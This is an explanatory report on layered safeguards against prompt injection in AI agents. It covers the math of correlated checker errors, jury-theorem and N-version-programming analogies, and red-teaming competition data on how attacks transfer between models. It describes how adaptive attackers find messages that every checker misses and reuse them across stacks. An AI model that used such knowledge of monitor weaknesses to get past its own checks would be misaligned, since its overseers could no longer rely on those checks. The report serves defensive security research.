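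A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a new attack would fail. On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default for many users, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 running in that mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. The attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios in the commissioned test, so both results can be correct. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) notes that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

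## When does a second check reduce the risk?

An obvious way to catch attacks that one checker misses is to add another. Suppose Dana's firm has an input checker that misses 10% of injections, and it adds a second that also misses 10%. If the second misses 10% of the injections that get past the first, only 1% will pass both. At the same rate, a third checker would reduce this to 0.1%, and six would let through one injection in a million.

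This multiplication is right only if the checkers err *independently*, meaning a miss by the first doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second. Two checkers trained on the same collection of old attacks probably won't err independently, because any attack unlike those in the collection is new to both.

### The joint miss rate

The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that every safeguard in a stack lets through. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is exactly

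p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the *error correlation*, a measure of how strongly the checks tend to err on the same cases. It is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the errors are identical. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to stacks of safeguards around language models.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each check scores 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The correlation is that average minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

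For Dana's two checkers, each standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.4, that is 0.01 + 0.036, or 4.6%, more than four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of language models judging agents' actions, so 0.4 isn't an extreme assumption.

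Still, the joint miss rate of 4.6% is less than half the 10% miss rate of a single checker. The second checker catches 54% of what the first one misses, whereas an independent checker would catch 90%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second check reduces the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. A positive correlation between the checks therefore shrinks the benefit, but removes it only if the second check misses everything the first one misses.

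The most accurate checker available isn't always the best one to add. Suppose the firm can choose between a second checker that misses 10%, with errors that have a correlation of 0.4 with the first checker's, and a cruder one that misses 30% but errs independently of the first. The joint miss rate is 4.6% with the more accurate checker and 3% with the cruder one. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, where the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair.

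Comparing correlations across pairs of checks with different miss rates can also be misleading. If one check misses 10% and the other misses 30%, their errors can't be identical, so their correlation can't exceed about 0.51. At that value, the 30% check misses everything the 10% check misses, so adding it catches nothing extra. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore much worse for this pair than for two checks that each miss 10%.

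### Who gets to block?

So far, either check has been able to block a message by itself, which is how a stack works. A *committee* is several models that judge the same input and vote on it. It can also require a majority or a unanimous vote before blocking a message.

Consider 10,000 messages, of which 10 carry an injection, and checkers that each miss 10% of injections and block 1% of harmless messages. If three such checkers err independently, on harmless messages as well as harmful ones, the expected results are:

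| Rule | Injections missed, out of 10 | Harmless messages blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1 | 100 |
| Any of three may block | 0.01 | 297 |
| Two of three must agree to block | 0.28 | 3 |
| All three must agree to block | 2.71 | 0.01 |

If any one of the three checkers can block a message, the committee misses almost no injections, because an injection has to fool all three. But false alarms almost triple, because one mistaken objection is enough to block a harmless message. Requiring all three to agree before blocking reduces false alarms but misses more injections than a single checker would, because an attacker has to fool only one of them. A majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single checker, so it seems an easy choice.

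That advantage assumes that the checkers make errors independently. If all three always gave the same verdict, every rule for combining their verdicts would produce the same results as one checker, and partial correlation moves the results closer to that case. When any one checker can block a message, correlation slightly reduces the total number of false alarms, because more of them fall on the same harmless messages. For two checkers with a 1% false alarm rate each, a correlation of 0.4 lowers the combined rate from about 2.0% to 1.6%.

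Littlewood and Strigini note that adding a checker to an any-may-block system can only increase the share of attacks it catches, but also adds false alarms, running costs and delay. A firm could also catch more attacks by making its existing checker stricter. Before buying a second checker, it should therefore compare the pair with the first checker alone, made strict enough to produce as many false alarms as the pair. If the single checker misses no more attacks than the pair, the second isn't worth buying.

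Littlewood and Strigini say that voting is fairly rare in security, though designers use it for some decisions about trust. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for compromised voters to control the outcome, but increases the risk that the honest voters won't reach a decision.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that is still the standard argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions: one of two possible answers is correct, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

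If voters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. A developer might conclude that many cheap, mediocre checkers will do as well as one excellent checker.

However, voters can violate the independence condition without influencing each other. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other's votes, but they have still heard the same witnesses and may share misconceptions. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors will be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions heat and noise, which can impair everyone's judgement at once.

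*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts the jury theorem to jurors who share evidence. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Even an ideal juror, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence, would vote to convict. Adding jurors makes up for individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but not for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and can't exceed it.

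There is also a limit to how many injections a committee of input checkers can catch if they all read the same email. Suppose that 5% of injections look harmless even to an ideal reader, perhaps because they resemble ordinary requests for documents, and that each checker agrees with the ideal reader 90% of the time. One checker catches 86% of injections and a majority of three catches about 92%, but even a committee of a thousand can't catch more than 95%.

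To get past this limit, the committee's members need different evidence from one another. Dietrich and List contrast their jury with one in which each juror sees the crime scene from a different angle and finds a separate clue. An action checker that reads Dana's request and the proposed tool call has information that isn't in the stranger's email, so it may catch an attack that no number of input checkers would recognise.

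### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had a similar idea to Condorcet's, called *N-version programming*. Several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. Some advocates thought each version wouldn't need to be especially reliable because redundancy would catch the errors, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

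*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates N-version programming to 1978 and reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Its expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test this assumption rigorously.

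Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program examined simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

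Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases. The difference is far too large to be chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

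Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis all occurred at both universities, so they weren't habits particular to one of them.

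Knight and Leveson discuss several good reasons not to generalise too far from one small program written by students. They also say their result shows only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it fails. Some of the method's proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

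The same data also provide evidence in favor of redundancy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson considered every possible group of three programs, majority voting was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. However, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and someone with three versions can't tell from the average which kind of group they have.

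### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Why would people who never communicate make the same mistakes? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that nothing more is needed than inputs that vary in difficulty. They define a function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version will fail on input x. Two versions chosen separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for any particular input they are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

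(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. In practice, inputs vary in difficulty, so separately written versions will fail together more often than independence predicts, no matter how strictly their developers are kept apart.

The same thing happens with injections. Suppose that 80% of them are easy, with a 2% chance of getting past any given checker, and 20% are hard, with a 42% chance. Each checker misses 10% overall. Two of them miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, even though neither influences the other. This is because the first checker removes nearly all the easy injections. 84% of the injections it misses are hard, so the second checker gets a much harder set.

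Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much this could matter for very reliable systems. They assumed a pattern of difficulty that they considered reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 per version. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, a majority vote would need five versions if they failed independently, but 17 under the assumed pattern.

A majority vote can make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time with three versions and about 98% of the time with 101. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, since adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the answer most people would give, even when that answer is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee give an example where a system improves until it has seven versions and then gets worse, because the extra versions no longer help much on easy inputs but still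 hurt on hard ones.

### Checks built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model has one difficulty function θ for all versions, so it in effect assumes that all developers find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If developers build two versions by deliberately different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes the *covariance* of the two functions. Covariance measures whether the functions tend to be high on the same inputs, and unlike variance, it can be negative.

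For example, suppose half of all injections use disguised text and half make a plausible request. Checker A misses 18% of the disguised ones and 2% of the plausible ones, and checker B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If they err independently within each kind, the pair misses 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, which is lower than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all injections. Two separately built checkers of A's type would miss 1.64%.

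Littlewood and his colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system before measuring it. But they advise that if two methods are equally reliable, using both should on average be at least as good as using one twice, as long as either one alone can prevent the failure. If one method is much less reliable, its extra failures may outweigh the benefit of using two different methods.

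The advice doesn't apply to majority voting. Suppose three kinds of attack each make up 5% of all attacks, and each of three checkers misses a different two of them. Every checker then misses 10% of attacks. No attack gets past all three, so none succeeds if any one checker can block it. But each of the three kinds gets past two checkers, so a majority vote misses all of them, or 15% of attacks. One checker alone, or three copies of it, would miss only 10%.

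Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways of making checks differ. Designers can keep the development teams apart, as Knight and Leveson did. They can also require the teams to use different methods, without knowing whether the methods have different weaknesses. The most ambitious approach, which Littlewood and Strigini call *tailored diversity*, is to find out what gets past the existing defences and choose the next one to be especially strong against it. They found many proposals for diverse security systems, but none that used this kind of tailoring.

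### When an attacker looks for the gap

The radar programs received random inputs, and nobody was trying to make them fail. Littlewood and Strigini argue, against some security engineers, that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because the owner of a system doesn't know who will attack it, when, or how, and probability is the normal way to reason about such uncertainty. But they accept that an attacker can make otherwise independent failures coincide.

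How much redundancy improves security depends on the threat and on how the copies are built and connected. Littlewood and Strigini examine the common objection that an attacker who can defeat one system can easily defeat two copies of it. Their example is the 13 root servers that helped direct internet traffic, any one of which was supposed to keep the service going on its own. Fires and floods at 13 distant sites are nearly independent, so the copies protect very well against those. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs 13 times the effort. If all the servers run software with the same flaw, an attacker who finds it can break into all of them with little extra work. If one corrupted server can mislead the others, extra servers only give the attacker more places to start.

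Two copies of the same checker model share the same flaws, so an attack that fools one is likely to fool the other. The attacker is then a common cause of failure, like a witness who lies to every member of Condorcet's jury, and can also practice the attack until it works.

An attacker also chooses which attacks to send. In the example with easy and hard injections, an attacker who learns which are hard will stop sending the easy ones. The miss rate then rises from 10% to 42% for one checker and from 3.6% to nearly 18% for the pair. The second checker still helps, but a test on the original mixture would have greatly overstated the pair's safety.

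An attacker can also look for a single message that both checkers reliably miss. If one exists, an attacker who finds it faces a joint miss rate of 100%, however low the average is. A stack that misses one injection in 100,000 would be very safe against random attacks, but an attacker needs to find the exception only once and can then send it to every firm with the same stack. Littlewood and Strigini therefore separate the time until the first successful intrusion from the period after it, when intruders may exploit the hole intensively until someone closes it. A low average may lengthen the first period, but it doesn't limit the harm in the second. Yang likewise warns that rates measured without an adaptive attacker are no protection against an attack aimed at the cases that every layer misses.

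Testing each safeguard separately against an adaptive attacker doesn't solve this problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the joint miss formula applies only when both checks evaluate the same input. If a tester finds one message that gets past the first checker and a different message that gets past the second, the other checker might still catch each one. The messages that pass both could be far fewer than the separate results suggest. In a real stack, the first safeguard may also change the text that the second one receives. Finding out what an attacker can do to the whole stack therefore requires attacking all the safeguards together.

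Littlewood and Strigini recommend at least measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack, because the attacker controls the mixture. Checkers A and B together miss 0.36% of disguised text and 0.36% of plausible requests, so an attacker gains nothing by switching from one kind of attack to the other. Even if the checkers' errors within each kind were as closely related as possible, the pair couldn't miss more than 2% of either kind, because one of the two checkers misses only 2% of it. Checker A alone would miss 18% of the attacks from someone who knew its weakness. As with any fixed test, these limits hold only for attacks like those tested.

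## Do different models fall for the same things?

Dana's firm might try to avoid shared errors by buying its two checkers from different companies. How much this helps depends on whether the companies' models make different mistakes. Researchers have the most data on ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, but public competitions have also measured how often an attack that beats one model also beats another.

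### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, most questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

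Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 60% of the models that err choose one wrong option, 30% choose another, and 10% choose the last. Two models that err independently would then agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The questions could therefore account for some of the gap between 33% and 60%.

The 60% figure also can't be used in the joint miss formula, because it doesn't measure how often two models err on the same question. A checker that must block or allow a message has only one way to be wrong about it, so two checkers that are wrong about the same message always agree.

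More accurate models agreed more often. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. The prediction rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Newer models may be converging, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but there are more mundane explanations for their shared errors. The questions that accurate models still get wrong are mostly the trickiest ones, which may each have one especially tempting wrong answer. And where the official answer is mistaken, accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

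Shared mistakes are a problem when one model grades another's work, because the judge will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company.

They also describe a parallel study by Goel and colleagues (2025), which measured similarity differently. Counting how often models agree isn't very informative when the models are good, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues' measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not just its final choice. They too found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.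 If that trend continues, a developer who uses one strong model to oversee another will benefit less from the oversight as both models improve.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how these similarities add up. In it, 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared mistakes explain only part of the difference, because some firms drew the same model and any sensible ranking will reject the least suitable applicants. Still, an applicant whom all 20 firms reject is much like an attack that 20 checkers all miss, and both are far more common than they would be if the decisions were independent.

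### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the error correlation directly. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

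Kohli converts this correlation into a number of *effective votes*, meaning how many independent voters would provide as much information as the panel:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

k is the number of judges, and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Correlated votes cancel each other's errors less well, so the average of k correlated votes has a larger variance, σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

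Kohli's panel provides 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. With the same average correlation, five judges would provide 1.95 and a hundred would provide only 2.52. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.56, however many judges join.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and compared the panel with its best member. The last column estimates how well the majority would have done if the judges had erred independently, after allowing for the fact that some items are harder than others:

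| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% |

The majority vote never clearly beat the best judge, though a developer would need a set of correct answers to find out which judge was best. On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. All nine agreed on an answer for 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those, so their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time.

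These were tests of language inference, not security, and nobody was trying to mislead the judges. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most. On an ambiguous pair of sentences, nine models might share a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose, and the test would count nine errors.

However, the correlation is close to the median of 0.43 that Yang found between models judging agents' actions. That task is much closer to a checker's job. If nine models had an average correlation of 0.43, their votes would be equivalent to about two independent votes. The formula for this estimate applies to panels that average their votes, so it doesn't give the miss rate of a stack in which any checker can block.

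### An attack competition with 13 models

An attack made for one model *transfers* if it also succeeds against a different one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest recent data on transfer, which come from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered office-style tools, coding and operating a computer.

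Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a file. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so they had more information than the stranger who emailed Dana. The organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters.

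Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on other models |
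|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. About 67 attacks, 2.5% of the whole set, worked on Opus 4.5. That total includes repeats of attacks that had already beaten it, at least half of which worked again, so attacks taken from other models succeeded against it less than 2% of the time.

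Suppose every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that beats the most resistant model would then beat all the others. If checkers behaved this way, adding a weaker one behind a stronger one would catch no additional attacks.

The competition results aren't quite that bad. Between 19% and 56% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 failed on another model, depending on the model. But the same models resisted a much larger share of the full set of attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, resisted 84% of all the attacks but at most 56% of those that had beaten Opus. Some of the failures were also luck, since even an attack repeated on the model it had already beaten didn't always work, so an attacker who could try again would do better.

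Only 44 attacks in the set had beaten Opus 4.5, so those percentages are imprecise. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that they may also exaggerate transfer, because participants could switch between models and reuse whatever had worked, though they didn't know which model was which. If someone perfected an attack on a weak model and then tried it on Opus 4.5, any success against Opus would come from an attack that had already beaten another model. Still, one text could beat several companies' models, which is what an attacker facing two checkers would need.

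Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attack texts that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. These counts are for the whole family, so no single text necessarily worked on all nine models. One participant wrote all 63, so the spread also reflects that person's persistence in trying a successful idea everywhere. Another family, of 19 texts from nine participants, also worked on nine models but in only three scenarios. Several people had evidently reached much the same idea, though they may have learned it from the same published techniques.

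The competition tested models as agents, not as checkers. A model that follows an injection while sorting mail might still recognise the same text if its only task were to look for injections. The competition therefore shows that agents share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how correlated two checkers' errors would be.

### Earlier and later competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The researchers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, and attacks that had beaten more robust models again transferred better than the rest. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

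This competition also produced clearer evidence that related models share weaknesses. The same attacks tended to work on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same was true of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. One reusable attack succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, compared with 33% on a model from Cohere and one from Meta. The two competitions' overall success rates aren't comparable, because the earlier competition included direct injections and didn't require attackers to hide what they had done.

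Gray Swan has continued to run these contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists a round in early 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a larger challenge that released new scenarios until 2 November and offered $300,000 in prizes. That challenge tested agents with their safeguards on, which is closer to what a firm like Dana's would use. Neither source reports transfer results, so the detailed figures are still for models that have since been replaced.

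Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models. When a few skilled attackers disproportionately influence the results, as Dziemian and colleagues think happened in the late 2025 competition, it is hard to tell whether two models share a weakness or whether the same people simply attacked both.

### Attacks that did not transfer

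Transfer was much rarer in a test of agents that handle payments. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models at its middle difficulty levels. Ten single-turn attacks got a model to make a payment it shouldn't have, and each worked on only one model. Of the 73 multi-turn attacks that succeeded at least once, 33 worked on one model, 28 worked on two, and none worked on more than five.

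Even so, the successes overlapped more than chance would predict. The success rate over all attacks and models was about 0.36%. If every attack had been equally strong and the models had failed independently at that rate, about three of the 2,809 attacks would have beaten two or more models, but 40 did. The attacks weren't equally strong, so this is probably the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some inputs are harder for all systems. An attack that fails on most models can therefore still be much more dangerous than average to a second checker.

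At the highest level, where the system prompt told the agent to comply with requests, 386 of 853 multi-turn attacks worked on at least one model, and 13 of them worked on 13 models. The researchers attribute this to the instruction rather than to the quality of the attacks. A developer can therefore create a shared weakness by giving different models the same bad instructions.

Attacks on images can be even more specific to one model. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altered images that made checkers classify harmless content as unsafe. They worked 76% to 86% of the time on the checker the researchers optimised them for, but at most 3.7% of the time on three others. The researchers attribute this to each checker having a different vision encoder, the component that converts an image into numbers. These attacks caused false alarms, so they don't show how often a harmful image that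 gets past one checker would also get past another.

Whether an attack transfers to a second model also depends on the attacker's goal. *MissClick* (2026) used altered images to mislead two models that work out where to click on a screen. Images meant to produce a click on a chosen spot transferred 2% to 9% of the time, while images meant to produce any wrong click transferred 14% to 55% of the time.

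Written injections may transfer between models more often than these image attacks did. The image attacks exploit how one model processes pixels, whereas a written injection relies on language that all these models process. But written attacks can also fail to transfer. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL but didn't transfer to any of the closed models they tested.

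### When a model checks its own family

Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, argues that using the same model for an agent and its checker leaves a blind spot. In Wang's tests, a planner turned a goal into a list of steps, an executor carried them out, and a critic judged whether the plan still matched the goal. The same model played all three roles. Wang put injections into the planner's input and ran 3,479 trials with nine models.

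With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the critic flagged at most 5% of the attacked plans for any kind of attack. Two outside judges scored a sample of the plans it had approved. The average scores were 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama, compared with 1.00 for plans made without an injection. So the critic had missed some plans that drifted from the user's goal.

Wang concludes that using different models is a prerequisite for security, but other results in the paper don't fit that conclusion well. The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of attacked plans that the critic flagged. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 68%, which Wang presents as the greatest vulnerability. By the paper's definition, however, GPT-5 as critic flagged 68% of the attacked plans that GPT-5 had written as planner, so a critic that shares its planner's model can clearly still detect some attacks.

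The Llama result is also puzzling. One of the two outside judges was Llama 3.3, and its scores correlated at 0.94 with those of the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. If Llama could notice problems as a judge but not as a critic, shared weights can't fully explain why the critic missed them. The question the model was asked, or the threshold for counting a deviation as a failure, may have mattered more. Wang also tested a separate form of self-critique and says it detected nothing on either model, but the paper's table gives average detection rates of about 4% for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama.

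Wang proposes having another company's model write its own plan for the same goal and flagging the original if the two differ too much. The method flagged most of the attacked plans from GPT-4o and Llama. But it also flagged every plan from DeepSeek-R1 in the attack trials, even though the attacks had left those plans unchanged. Two competent planners can choose different steps, so the method may produce many false alarms, but the paper reports detection rates only for attacked plans.

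The second planner also never received the injected text, so its advantage could have come from having clean input rather than from being a different model. A fairer test would keep the planner, the attack and the critic's instructions the same, and change only the critic's model.

*PlanFlip* therefore doesn't settle the question. The 2025 competition gives stronger reason to worry about checkers from the agent's own model family, because similar attacks worked on related models. Claude Code's auto mode pairs a Claude agent with a Claude checker, but the checker is shielded, so an injection that would work on both models can't reach the checker directly.

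### Why do models share weaknesses?

The most obvious cause of shared errors is common ancestry. Developers often build new models from old ones, and the new model can inherit the old one's faults. In Kim and colleagues' data, when a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Across the whole Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8 points more.

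Known ancestry can't explain most of the overlap, since models of average accuracy from different companies still gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. But some models may have undisclosed connections. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which would help explain why 11 of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues questioned named the wrong developer.

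Shared training data could plausibly make even unrelated models fall for the same attacks, because developers all draw on the public web. This is hard to test, since most leading developers don't disclose what they train on, and Kim and colleagues' regression doesn't include a measure of shared data. They do mention research showing that one model's internal representations can be translated into another's, as we would expect if different models learn similar things from similar text. This research doesn't establish whether the models also learn the same weaknesses to injection.

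Dziemian and colleagues put more emphasis on training methods. Every developer trains agents to follow instructions, and an injection is an instruction in the wrong place. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also suggests that widely successful attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But CAISI contributed to the competition's analysis, so this isn't independent support.

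The explanation fits the attacks that worked on several companies' models, but no one has tested it by training otherwise identical models in different ways. Similar training also does not make all models equally vulnerable. In the transfer test, 45% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. In the competition, the success rate against the most vulnerable model was 17 times the rate against the least vulnerable, and success rates had no statistically significant relationship with the models' general ability.

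Models may also share errors because some cases are difficult. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. On the first dataset, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% with finer groups. Even on the dataset where difficulty explained the most, about two thirds of the gap remained unexplained.

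But people and models may find different cases hard. The nine judges often reported a contradiction where most people saw none, and a measure of difficulty based on people would miss such cases. If "difficult" means difficult for language models in general, then difficulty explains the overlap almost by definition, and we still have to explain why those cases are difficult. The reason could be training data or training methods, so difficulty and training aren't really competing explanations.

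If Dana's firm buys its second checker from a different company, it removes known common ancestry, but it may do little about data and methods that the whole industry shares. The firm could measure the overlap in weaknesses without knowing its cause, by testing each candidate against attacks that get past its present checker. This is the tailored diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommended. The firm would have to repeat the test as attacks changed. *APort Vault* found that switching models would probably defeat a particular known attack, but warns that it provides no general protection.

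## How much protection do stacks and committees give?

Dana's firm needs to know how much safer another safeguard would make its assistant. A key unanswered question in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda from November, is whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance. A few recent experiments have measured how much failures overlap in particular sets of safeguards.

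### Two checkers, or a checker and some rules

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, of which 560 were labeled block, 379 allow and 180 warn. The test assumed that an attacker had already compromised the agent, so each safeguard received only the proposed action. One safeguard was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were checkers: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

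Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). They both missed 29 of the same actions (5.2%), compared with the 6 or so (1.1%) expected if their errors were independent. The rule layer missed more, 13.4%, but it and Opus both missed only 7 of the same actions (1.3%), about as many as independence predicts. So Haiku caught about half of the dangerous actions that Opus missed, while the rule layer caught 88%.

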